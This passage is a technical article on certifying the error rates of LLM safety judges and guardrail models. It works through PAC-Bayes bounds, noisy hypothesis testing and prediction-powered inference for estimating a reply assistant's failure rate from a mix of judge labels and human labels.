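*PAC-Bayes* bounds use this freedom. They start from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible judges that doesn't depend on the sample, and add a smaller margin for judges the prior weights more heavily. The bound is valid for any such prior, even one that doesn't express anyone's beliefs, but a badly chosen prior makes the bound wide.

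### A larger share of δ for shorter codes

One way to choose the prior is to write every possible judge as a binary code, such that no code is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, a result from coding theory, then guarantees that the sum of 2^(−L) over all codes is at most 1, where L is a code's length in bits. The operator can therefore give each judge a share δ·2^(−L) without exceeding δ in total. With Hoeffding's inequality, this gives

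risk ≤ R̂ + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where R̂ is the training error and n the number of training examples. The bound holds for all judges at once, so the operator can choose one after seeing the data, by any method. The memorising judge gets no useful guarantee because its code has to contain the labels of all 10,000 comments.

Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this kind to obtain the first non-vacuous guarantees for large language models, which covered next-token prediction. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, by Lamb, Torr and Rudner, applies the idea to a judge's risk on new prompt-response pairs.

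### Describing a trained judge in 80 bits

Lamb and colleagues start with a guardrail model, a language model already trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They freeze its weights and train a small addition to them, so the code has to describe only that addition.

The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two narrow trained matrices to each weight matrix. Even after compression, this takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits. A more economical method, TinyLoRA, trains only a few multipliers:

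W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here W₀ is a frozen weight matrix. The matrices U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W₀, and the P matrices are random but fixed. Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. In the version that Lamb and colleagues build on, all matrices in a layer share the same numbers. With u = 1, Llama-Guard-3-8B has 32 trained numbers, one per layer.

After ordinary training, *quantisation* rounds each number to one of a few allowed values. At 2 bits, the allowed values are −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a scale. The 32 numbers take 64 bits, and a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all layers, which reduces the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

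They then try to shorten the code further with a lossless compressor and keep whichever version is shorter. In the experiments, a few more bits record that choice, the random seed and the selected configuration. The finished code has length |h|.

The eight billion frozen weights, the fixed matrices and the decompressor add nothing to |h| because they are part of the decoder, which must not depend on the training sample.

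### The bound for Llama-Guard-3-8B

A decoder also has to know where the code ends, so the full description begins with its length. Lamb and colleagues write this length in a standard format, the Elias δ code (its δ has nothing to do with the failure probability), which brings the total to

L = |h| + ⌊log₂|h|⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂|h|⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For |h| = 80, L is 80 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 91.

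They also replace Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter PAC-Bayes theorem. In its general form, the theorem covers a judge drawn at random from a distribution chosen after training. The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far that distribution is from the prior. When the operator deploys one particular judge, this divergence is the logarithm of 1 over its prior probability, which is at most L ln 2. The certificate is the smallest value, over all λ > 0, of

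[1 − exp(−(λR̂ + C)/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)], with C = L ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ).

The theorem holds for every λ simultaneously, so choosing the best one uses up none of δ. The result is the same as the largest p that satisfies

R̂ ln(R̂/p) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − p)) ≤ C/n.

With no training errors, the bound simplifies to 1 − exp(−C/n). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the 80-bit code gives C = 63.1 + 8.0 = 71.0 and a bound of 0.7 percent. The 576-bit code gives C = 418.3 and a bound of 4.1 percent.

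| Training error | Bound used | 576 bits | 80 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | PAC-Bayes | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| 0% | Hoeffding with code lengths | 14.4% | 5.7% |
| 10% | PAC-Bayes | 20.8% | 14.0% |
| 10% | Hoeffding with code lengths | 24.4% | 15.7% |

The shared scale helps more at a training error of 10 percent, where it lowers the bound by almost 7 percentage points. The PAC-Bayes formula could be slightly tighter still, because the factor 2 + √(2n) is needed only for judges drawn at random. A union bound over single judges gives the same inequality without that factor. In the 80-bit example with no errors, removing it would lower the bound from 0.71 to 0.66 percent.

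Only the labelled sample is random in this certificate. The starting model, the target and the source of the prompts and responses are fixed.

### Five guardrail models on four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They trained each on four public safety datasets and computed certificates at δ = 0.05 from the same training examples. LoRA-GT gave the tightest certificate for every model and dataset. The table shows its best and worst certificates across the five models, with each judge's error on separate test data in brackets.

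| Dataset | Training examples | Tightest certificate | Loosest certificate | Test error with ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% (15.8%) | 39.5% (20.4%) | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8% (15.8%) | 30.5% (20.2%) | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8% (15.1%) | 32.2% (28.2%) | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% (16.2%) | 22.6% (21.3%) | 14.0–14.6% |

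The certificates for ordinary LoRA were vacuous on all four datasets. Even on BeaverTails, a code of 800,000 bits gives an error bound of about 84 percent for a judge with no training errors.

Lamb and colleagues describe LoRA-GT's loss of accuracy as generally slight. That fits the three Qwen3Guard models on BeaverTails, where the test error rose by just over 2 points. But on Egida it rose by 3 to 9 points, and the smaller Llama Guard's error on Aegis rose from 11.8 to 28.2 percent. Most of the loss on BeaverTails came from training so few numbers, not from rounding them.

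They also certified the *Brier risk*, the average squared difference between the judge's probability of "unsafe" and the label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. It measures whether the probabilities are good enough to set thresholds on, which a judge that abstains needs. The tightest certificate was 0.129 on BeaverTails, with a test value of 0.122, and the loosest was 0.337 on Egida, with a test value of 0.140. All five Egida certificates are above 0.25, the Brier risk of a judge that always answers 50 percent, so they don't show that the judge's probabilities are better than a constant.

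The size of the starting model mattered less than the length of the code. On BeaverTails, the smallest Qwen3Guard had a certificate of 17.4 percent and the largest had one of 16.9 percent. Across the adaptation methods, shorter codes went with tighter certificates in 39 of 40 comparisons. This is partly because the formula adds a penalty for length. The more informative finding is that such short codes could keep the training error low enough for the penalty to matter.

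### When rounding further makes the bound worse

Using fewer bits shortens the code but changes the judge. Lamb and colleagues found that rounding LoRA-GT raised the training error by an average of 0.4 points at 4 bits and 6.5 points at 2 bits. Without searching for a better scale, the increase at 2 bits would have been 12.5 points. The natural choice, the smallest scale that fits the largest number, rounds many of the smaller numbers to zero at 2 bits. A smaller scale keeps more of them but cuts off the largest.

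The shorter code can be worth the extra errors when n is small, because the penalty is roughly proportional to |h|/n. Suppose a judge with 32 trained numbers has a training error of 15 percent at 4 bits and 17 percent at 2 bits. With 792 examples, the 2-bit version has the better certificate, 36.0 percent against 39.8. With 300,567 examples, the 4-bit version is better, at 16.0 percent against 17.8. The experiments followed the same pattern, with 2 bits giving the tightest certificates on average on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and 4 bits on Aegis and BeaverTails.

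### Training data or held-out data

The operator could instead keep some labelled comments out of training and compute an ordinary bound from them. Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches, holding out between 0.1 and 50 percent of the training data. The PAC-Bayes certificate was tighter when they held out very little, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bound became tighter when they held out about 10 percent of Egida (roughly 80 examples) or OpenAI Moderation (roughly 130), and about 1 percent of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

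This comparison understates the advantage of holding data out, because a held-out bound doesn't require a short code, so the operator can use ordinary LoRA, which was more accurate. On Egida, the best LoRA judges made 17 errors on the 196 test examples. Lamb and colleagues report the best of six LoRA configurations for each of the five models, so a valid bound has to divide δ by 30. The exact bound is then about 16 percent, less than half the tightest PAC-Bayes certificate of 36.0 percent. Adding the 196 examples to the training data would have lowered that certificate by only two or three percentage points.

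*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) reports a similar result for smaller datasets of around 30 points. Foong optimised both the prior and the form of the bound on simple artificial tasks. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with a common type of held-out bound, but looser than the sharpest held-out bounds.

Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound depends only on the error count and sample size, so it can't be used to explain why some judges generalise better than others. This is a good reason for researchers to study PAC-Bayes bounds, but it doesn't matter to an operator who only needs a small, valid bound.

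Choosing a judge by its certificate can lead to a worse judge. With the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, the configuration with the tightest certificate, 39.4 percent, had a test error of 20.4 percent. The configuration chosen on a held-out tenth of the data had a looser certificate, 56.8 percent, but a lower test error, 16.8 percent. Across the four datasets the difference was small, with an average test error of 21.7 percent when choosing by certificate and 20.9 percent when choosing on held-out data.

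### Benchmark labels as the target

The theorem assumes that each prompt and response has one correct label, given by a fixed function, and the experiments treat the benchmark's labels as correct. This assumption is hard to maintain on BeaverTails. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected several annotations for most prompt-response pairs, and report in *BeaverTails* that annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68 percent of the time. If that is the chance that two annotators of the same pair agree, even the best possible judge would disagree with a randomly chosen annotation at least 9 percent of the time. More than half of the certified 16.9 percent could therefore come from disagreement among people.

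*CourtGuard* (2026) interprets the disagreement as evidence that many of the cases are borderline, and finds that labels flip when checked against a different safety policy. The certificate still bounds disagreement with BeaverTails annotators, but it doesn't carry over to an operator whose rule separates safe from unsafe differently.

Lamb and colleagues say that human or expert labels define the target, but for Aegis 2.0 this is only partly true. They count a conversation as unsafe if either the prompt or the response is labelled unsafe. People labelled all the prompts, but according to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a person supplied the response label on only 4,682 of 30,007 training rows. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports that human annotators and a jury of language models labelled the responses. When the prompt is safe, the response label decides the conversation's label,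 so the certificate may bound how often the fine-tuned judge disagrees with other language models.

### Repeated prompts

The theorem requires independent examples, but the datasets contain many repeats. The full BeaverTails dataset has 333,963 rows but only 99,734 distinct pairs and 16,851 distinct prompts. Lotfi and colleagues note that random draws from a pool with repeats are still independent, but the guarantee then covers only further draws from that pool.

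An operator who wants a certificate for new prompts should count each prompt once, just as one would count a whole thread of comments once. Counting about 16,000 prompts instead of 300,567 rows would raise the tightest BeaverTails certificate from 16.9 percent to about 20 percent.

Repetition also makes the test errors a less reliable check. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* found that 11.2 percent of the Aegis test rows share a prompt with the training data.

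### A fixed generator and prompt stream

Each certificate covers one source of responses. For BeaverTails, the source is Alpaca-7B answering deliberately provocative questions, and for Aegis 2.0 it is Mistral-7B. Egida mixes responses from ten open models, and its certificate applies to the mixture but not to any one of them. On OpenAI Moderation, the judge sees only prompts. None of these sources resembles the website's own reply assistant. A certificate computed for that assistant would become invalid if the site replaced the assistant's model, changed its system prompt or attracted different users.

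Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that recomputing a certificate for an existing judge takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new source. That is true, but people have to label the sample, and once they have, the operator no longer needs PAC-Bayes. Because the judge was fixed before the new sample was drawn, the exact bound applies with no penalty for the length of the code. If an 80-bit judge errs on 15 percent of 792 new examples, the exact bound is about 17 percent, while the PAC-Bayes formula gives about 34 percent.

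### Whether the starting model has seen the data

The frozen model may have been trained extensively on data similar to the sample, but it must not depend on the sample itself. If its developers had trained it on these labelled examples, it could have memorised them, and an 80-bit addition would then appear to achieve a low error with almost no added complexity. Keeping some of the examples out of fine-tuning would not help, because the frozen model would already have been trained on them.

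Lamb and colleagues reply that the four benchmarks are standard evaluation sets for these models, and that they are not aware of them being in the models' training data. This reply is weak for Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, because they compute those certificates on the published *training* splits. Developers who evaluate on a benchmark have a reason to keep its test split out of their training data, but not its training split.

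Public information doesn't establish whether Qwen3Guard was trained on the data used to certify it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training samples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, but doesn't name the datasets they came from. It reports results on BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and OpenAI Moderation, and Lamb and colleagues drew their certification sample from the OpenAI Moderation evaluation set. If those results influenced which version the team released, the model depends on that data even if it wasn't trained on it.

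There are signs that Llama Guard's training prompts overlap with those in BeaverTails and Aegis2.0. The first version's training prompts came from Anthropic's data on harmlessness, according to *Llama Guard* (2023), and *TRACE* (2026) lists Anthropic's data among the sources for Llama Guard 3. Ji and colleagues also took BeaverTails prompts from an Anthropic dataset, and *Aegis2.0* (2025) names another as one of its sources. Both datasets used new responses and labels, so this is not evidence that Llama Guard was trained on the labelled examples. It could still do better on prompts from its training data than on new ones.

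An operator can avoid the problem by using comments written after the starting model was released, which its developers can't have used. The website's own recent comments would meet this condition and would also come from the stream the judge will moderate.

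## Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge and a few human labels

A new source of responses needs new human labels, which cost far more than a judge's. Suppose the website's operator wants to show that the reply assistant's failure rate, the share of its drafts that the designer would reject, is below 25 percent. People have labelled 100 drafts. The judge has labelled the same 100 and another 10,000, and δ is 0.05.

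If the operator ignores the judge, the exact bound certifies the assistant when people reject 17 or fewer of the 100 drafts. An assistant with a true failure rate of 15 percent passes in 76 percent of samples, and one with a rate of 20 percent passes in 27 percent. Judge labels are worth using if they raise these chances of passing without producing more false certificates.

The drafts in both samples are random, while the assistant, the judge and the target are fixed. The operator assumes, but does not test, that both samples represent future drafts and that people supplied the target's labels.

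### Adjusting the limit for the judge's mistakes

The judge's *true positive rate* T is the share of bad drafts that it flags, and its *false positive rate* F is the share of good drafts that it flags. If the assistant's failure rate is R, the judge flags a share

p = F + (T − F)R

of all drafts. When T is larger than F, p rises with R. A failure rate below 25 percent then means the same as a flagged share below F + 0.25(T − F), which is 0.30 for a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1.

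Feng and colleagues turn this into a test, which they call noisy hypothesis testing. The operator estimates T and F from the 100 drafts that have both kinds of label, computes the new limit, and lowers it by a margin for chance errors. If 25 of the 100 drafts are bad, the variance behind the margin is

0.30 × 0.70/10,000 + 0.25² × 0.9 × 0.1/25 + 0.75² × 0.1 × 0.9/75 = 0.000021 + 0.000225 + 0.000675.

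The three terms come, in order, from the judge's 10,000 labels, the estimate of T and the estimate of F. The margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 0.050, because a normal variable falls more than that far below its mean 5 percent of the time. The operator therefore certifies the assistant if the judge flags less than 0.250 of the 10,000 drafts. This threshold equals the original limit only by coincidence.

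The judge's 10,000 labels contribute only about 2 percent of the variance, and unlimited judge labels would move the limit only from 0.250 to 0.251. The rest of the variance comes from the 100 human labels, mostly through the estimate of F.

If the operator knew T and F exactly, only the first term would remain, and the assistant would pass with an estimated failure rate of up to 24.1 percent. When the operator has to estimate both rates, the limit is 18.8 percent. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". Reducing the human part of the variance to the size of the judge's part would take about 4,300 human labels, enough that the operator would hardly need the judge.

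### When the judge's labels help

For large samples, Feng and colleagues derive a condition for the noisy test to certify acceptable models more often than human labels alone. Writing L for the limit, it is

(T − F)² > [L²T(1 − T)/R + (1 − L)²F(1 − F)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)].

With T = 0.9, F = 0.1 and a limit of 25 percent, this holds only if the true failure rate is above about 18 percent. The judge would then help only with assistants whose failure rates are so close to the limit that they seldom pass anyway.

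The condition is stricter than it should be. The proof bases the human-only test's margin on the true failure rate, but Feng and colleagues define the test with a wider margin based on the 25 percent limit. With the wider margin, an assistant with a failure rate of 15 percent passes the noisy test in about 82 percent of samples and the human-only test in 76 percent. At a failure rate of 10 percent, it passes the noisy test in 97 percent of samples and the human-only test in 99 percent. The figures for the noisy test rely on the normal approximation.

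Feng and colleagues ran experiments on simulated labels and three public datasets, and the results fit the general pattern. On two of the datasets, the models under test were classifiers of toxic comments or hate speech with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and a failure was a wrong classification. On the third, a failure was an unsafe response from Alpaca-7B. The judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Across 1,000 repetitions of each setting, they report that the rate of false certificates stayed within the 5 percent limit. The noisy test beat human labels alone when the judge was good. In a simulation with T = 0.95, raising F from 0.05 to 0.50 removed this advantage.

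On the toxic comments, they combined two judges with different prompts and counted a failure only when both flagged it. They report a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than with either prompt alone. The higher true positive rate is puzzling, because requiring both flags can't catch more failures than either judge catches alone. The single-prompt runs must have differed in some other way.

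### The 5 percent guarantee is approximate

Feng and colleagues promise in their abstract to control false certificates at finite sample sizes. Their theorem bounds the probability of a false certificate by δ plus a remainder of order 1/√10,000 + 1/√25 + 1/√75 in this example. That sum is 0.33, and it is multiplied by a constant they don't give. The proof replaces the estimated margin with a Taylor expansion and then uses the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds how far the distribution of an average can be from normal. Both steps are accurate for large samples, but neither gives the operator a numerical bound at n = 100.

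The theorem also states its probability conditional on the human-labelled sample, which can't be right. Once the operator has estimated T and F, the limit is fixed, and 10,000 judge labels leave so little randomness that a false certificate is usually either almost certain or almost impossible. The proof instead averages over the estimates of T and F.

The error can be large even with a good judge. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 25 percent, so any certificate is false. The judge never flags a good draft and flags 96 percent of the bad ones. It is therefore wrong on 1 percent of drafts, and the probability that it makes no mistakes on the 100 human-labelled drafts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent.

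In those samples the operator estimates T = 1 and F = 0, so the second and third variance terms are zero and the limit on the share of drafts flagged by the judge becomes 24.3 percent. The judge flags 24.0 percent of drafts on average, so the observed share falls below the limit in 75 percent of those samples. The overall probability of a false certificate is about 27 percent, more than five times δ.

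Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the human-labelled sample is extremely small, such as fewer than five labels. Here the sample has 100 labels and failures are common, but the approximation's precision depends on how often the judge's rarer kind of mistake appears in the sample, and a good judge makes few mistakes of any kind.

An unlucky sample can also make the test certify a classifier that exceeds the limit. In one of their examples, a hate-speech classifier was wrong on 41 percent of tweets, above the limit of 30 percent. The operator's 25 human labels gave estimates of T = 1 and F = 0.53, which raised the limit on the judge's flag rate to 0.67 before the margin. The judge flagged only 0.447 of the tweets, so the test certified the classifier. With three other samples of 25, the estimates of F were 0, 0.08 and 0.16.

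### An exact version of the test

Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds as a remedy. One way to use them is to give a third of δ to each of three bounds: a lower bound T₋ on the true positive rate, a lower bound F₋ on the false positive rate, and an upper bound p₊ on the flagged share. If all three hold and T₋ is larger than p₊, the failure rate is at most

(p₊ − F₋)/(T₋ − F₋).

The calculation uses the lower bounds on both the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate because, for a given flag rate, more unflagged outputs are real failures if the judge misses more of them, and more flagged outputs are real failures if it raises fewer false alarms.

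Suppose people reject 10 of the 100 drafts. The judge flags 9 of those 10, 9 of the 90 good drafts, and 1,800 of the other 10,000. The bounds are T₋ = 0.53, F₋ = 0.04 and p₊ = 0.19, which give a failure rate of at most 29.9 percent. The operator can't certify a rate below 25 percent with this method, although the exact bound from the 100 human labels alone is 16.4 percent.

Most of the loss comes from T₋, which is computed from only ten bad drafts. Splitting δ three ways and assuming the worst value of every rate at once add to it. A more careful exact test could do better, but it would still have to estimate T from the same ten drafts.

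### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating T and F. The operator takes the share of the 10,000 drafts that the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average error on the 100 human-labelled drafts:

estimate = (judge's share on 10,000) − (judge's share on 100 − people's share on 100).

On average, the judge flags the same share of drafts in both samples, so the two shares cancel and leave the true failure rate. This works for any judge, including a useless one. In the example with 10 bad drafts, the judge flags 18 percent in both samples and people reject 10 percent, so the estimate is 18 − (18 − 10) = 10 percent.

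Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact variance. Let e be the share of drafts on which the judge and people disagree. Then

variance = p(1 − p)/10,000 + (e − (p − R)²)/100.

The second term is small when the judge rarely disagrees with people. If T = 0.9, F = 0.1 and R = 0.25, then e = 0.10 and p − R = 0.05, so the variance is 0.000021 + 0.000975.

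A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies both of the judge's shares by a number λ. Setting λ = 0 uses the human labels alone, and λ = 1 gives the plain method. The variance is smallest at λ = 0.71 in this example. The table compares standard errors of the estimated failure rate when the true rate is 25 percent.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.043 |
| Noisy test, estimated T and F | 0.038 |
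| Prediction-powered inference | 0.032 |
| PPI++, best λ | 0.029 |
| Noisy test, known T and F | 0.006 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than an estimate corrected with T and F. The noisy test relies on the same correction formula, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use to adjust disease rates for errors in a medical test.

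The noisy test has a larger standard error than PPI++ because it uses the human labels only to assess the judge and leaves out how many of the 100 drafts people rejected. The fraction they rejected is itself an estimate of the failure rate, with a standard error of 0.043. Averaging it with the noisy test's estimate, with more weight on the one with less variance, lowers the standard error from 0.038 to 0.029, the same as PPI++.

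Feng and colleagues found in their own experiments that prediction-powered methods usually had more power than the noisy test. They defend the noisy test as a diagnostic tool, because T and F show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. But an operator can compute both rates from the same 100 drafts and still use another method for the certificate.

### Finite-sample forms

The usual prediction-powered test also relies on a normal quantile. It fails in the same way with the judge that catches 96 percent of failures, although Feng and colleagues call its control of false certificates trivial to show. When that judge makes no mistake on the 100 drafts, the estimated variance of the correction is zero and the test issues a false certificate. This again happens in about 27 percent of all samples.

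Replacing the normal quantile with Hoeffding's inequality restores the guarantee but makes the bound too loose to be useful. Human labels alone have a Hoeffding radius of 0.12. The judge's error on a draft can be −1, 0 or 1, a range twice as wide as that of a human label, which doubles the radius of the correction. Giving the correction only half of δ raises its radius further, to 0.27, and the judge's 10,000 labels add another 0.01. The total exceeds 0.25, so the prediction-powered estimate would have to be negative to certify a failure rate below 25 percent.

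The inequality allows for a judge that is wrong on every draft, but this judge is wrong on a tenth of them. A useful finite-sample bound therefore has to adapt to the variance. The empirical Bernstein bound does, but it is still too wide at this sample size because the part of its radius that does not depend on the variance is already 0.21.

Exact bounds work better. The failure rate equals the share of drafts the judge flags, plus the share that are bad but unflagged (misses), minus the share that are good but flagged (false alarms). The operator can bound these three shares separately, using a third of δ for each. In the sample with 10 bad drafts, the flagged share is at most 18.8 percent, misses are at most 5.9 percent of all drafts, and false alarms are at least 3.9 percent. The failure rate is therefore at most 18.8 + 5.9 − 3.9 = 20.8 percent.

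The next table shows upper bounds from this one sample. The middle column adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate of 10 percent.

| Method | Normal approximation | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, exact | 14.9% | 16.4% |
| Noisy test, exact bounds on T, F and p | 16.2% | 29.9% |
| Prediction-powered, Hoeffding | 15.1% | 38.5% |
| Prediction-powered, exact bounds | 15.1% | 20.8% |

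A betting bound on the correction could lower the last figure to about 18.3 percent, but only with the best stake chosen in hindsight. Human labels alone still give the smallest guaranteed bound. A yes-or-no label permits an exact binomial bound, so requiring a guarantee loosens the bound very little. The judge's errors take three values, and no equally tight bound is available for their average.

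An operator with few human labels should expect judge labels to tighten the certificate only if the judge very rarely disagrees with people. Suppose people reject 20 of the 100 drafts, the judge agrees with them on all 100, and it flags 2,000 of the other 10,000. The exact prediction-powered bound is then 24.9 percent, just low enough for a certificate, while human labels alone give 27.7 percent. The operator must choose between the two methods before seeing the labels, or else divide δ between the methods.

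### Choosing a setting with both kinds of label

An operator may want to adjust the system until its failure rate is acceptable. Suppose a filter withholds drafts that look risky, and a setting q controls how strict it is. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, choose q using a small labelled sample and a large sample whose labels come from a model. If R(q) is the rate of bad drafts that get past the filter, the chosen setting q̂ satisfies

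P[R(q̂) ≤ 0.25] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability covers both samples.

The operator tests the settings in a fixed order, as when testing a judge's confidence thresholds, but computes each upper bound from the prediction-powered estimate. This method extends risk-controlling prediction sets, which originally required the risk to fall steadily as the setting became stricter. Einbinder and colleagues prove that a fixed order makes this requirement unnecessary.

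They also observe that prediction-powered intervals with finite-sample guarantees are often too conservative, which fits the figures in the table. They therefore propose a separate procedure for yes-or-no losses, which uses the fact that such losses can take only two values.

The experiments tested the approach on image classification with few labels and on deciding when a language model can stop reading a text before classifying it. Model-supplied labels made the results less conservative and less variable when those labels were reasonably accurate. Neither experiment used a language model as a judge. The method requires the operator to fix the labeling model in advance.

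### How many human labels a judge can replace

If the judge's labels correlate only weakly with human labels, a better statistical method can't make up for it. Let ρ be this correlation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives large-sample formulas which imply that even unlimited judge labels leave a variance of (1 − ρ²) times that of human labels alone, unless the operator has outside knowledge of T and F. Without that knowledge, 100 human labels combined with unlimited judge labels give the same variance as 100/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

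The table applies this to the judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, which mislabels 10 percent of drafts regardless of the assistant's failure rate.

| Assistant's failure rate | ρ² | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.57 | 233 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 164 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 134 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 107 |

The judge becomes less useful as the assistant improves, because its false alarms far outnumber the few real failures. At a failure rate of 1 percent, about 11 of every 12 drafts that the judge flags are good, so its flags provide little information about the true rate.

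Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. For large samples, this follows from counting errors. The judge's errors are missed failures plus false alarms, and the model's failures are missed failures plus caught failures. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, there are at least as many false alarms as caught failures, so at least half of the judge's flags are wrong.

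The best such judge catches every failure and raises one false alarm for each. Its squared correlation with people's labels is

ρ² = (1 − 2R)/(2(1 − R)),

which is below one half for every failure rate R between 0 and one half. At R = 0.25 it is one third, so 67 human labels with the judge's help would do the work of 100. This calculation assumes that the judge flags bad drafts more often than good ones.

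The limit matters most for the newest models, since an equally capable judge may not be available. But the limit depends on how the judge's rate of grading errors compares with the model's rate of failures, so a judge that writes worse replies than the model can still avoid it if it is good at recognising bad ones.

The formula also assumes that the operator knows the best λ. In practice the operator estimates it from the human labels, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a non-asymptotic analysis of prediction-powered inference, shows that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when the correlation is too low for the sample size. For normally distributed scores, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 with 100 human labels and 0.24 with 20. The judge in the table has a correlation well above 0.10 at every failure rate shown. If an operator wants separate figures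 for small groups of drafts, with only 20 or so labels in each, the correlation could easily be too low.

### When the judge's error rates change

With the noisy test, an operator can reuse one assistant's human labels for the next only if the two assistants' failures are equally easy for the judge to detect. The assistants' failure rates can differ, since T and F describe the judge.

Suppose the operator estimated T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 on last year's assistant. The new assistant writes more polished drafts, and the judge catches only 70 percent of its failures. If its true failure rate is 30 percent, the judge flags 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 28 percent of its drafts, and correcting for judge error with the old rates gives an estimated failure rate of 22.5 percent. With 100 old human labels, the test issues a false certificate about 16 percent of the time. With 1,000 old labels, this probability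 rises to about 60 percent because the margin is narrower.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this bias is proportional to 1/(T − F). Fiedler compared the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals from resampling.

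| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, same rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

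On biology, the correction with shared rates more than doubled the judge's error and made the wrong model look like the clear winner. The judge barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (T − F was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Even PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting T − F for each model and checking whether the two values differ, but this check can miss a bad estimate. In the mathematics results, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, yet the estimate with shared rates was confidently wrong. An operator therefore needs some human labels for every new assistant, and using those labels directly is safer than reusing old rates.

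### Judges with bounded error rates

Outside knowledge about the judge can make up for a shortage of human labels. If the operator is sure that F lies between 0.05 and 0.15, an estimate that implies F = 0.25 must be partly due to chance. Shen and colleagues restrict T and F to set ranges and fit them together with the failure rate by maximum likelihood, which finds the allowed values that make both samples most probable.

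In their experiments, the ranges were intervals with 75 percent posterior probability, computed from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ on toxic comments and on the safety of Alpaca-7B's responses, roughly the benefit of having 110 human labels instead of 100. Fitting separate rates for drafts on which the judge was more confident and those on which it was less confident reduced the error by up to about 23 percent on the comments and more than 30 percent on the responses, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

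These gains don't carry over to a certificate. The theory covers large samples and fixed values of T and F, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover ranges for them computed from the same labels. A wrong value also causes a bias that more data can't remove. In the running example, an operator who fixes F at 0.12 when it is 0.10 underestimates the failure rate by about 1.8 percentage points. The same error in T lowers the estimate by only 0.6 points, because good drafts outnumber bad ones by three to one.

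Feng and colleagues tried a similar restriction in the noisy test. The restricted test certified good models more often, but they warn that it can become invalid if the true rates lie outside the assumed range. An operator could justify a range by computing an exact bound from earlier human labels and allocating part of δ to that bound. This requires the judge to make the same kinds of mistakes on the new assistant's drafts.
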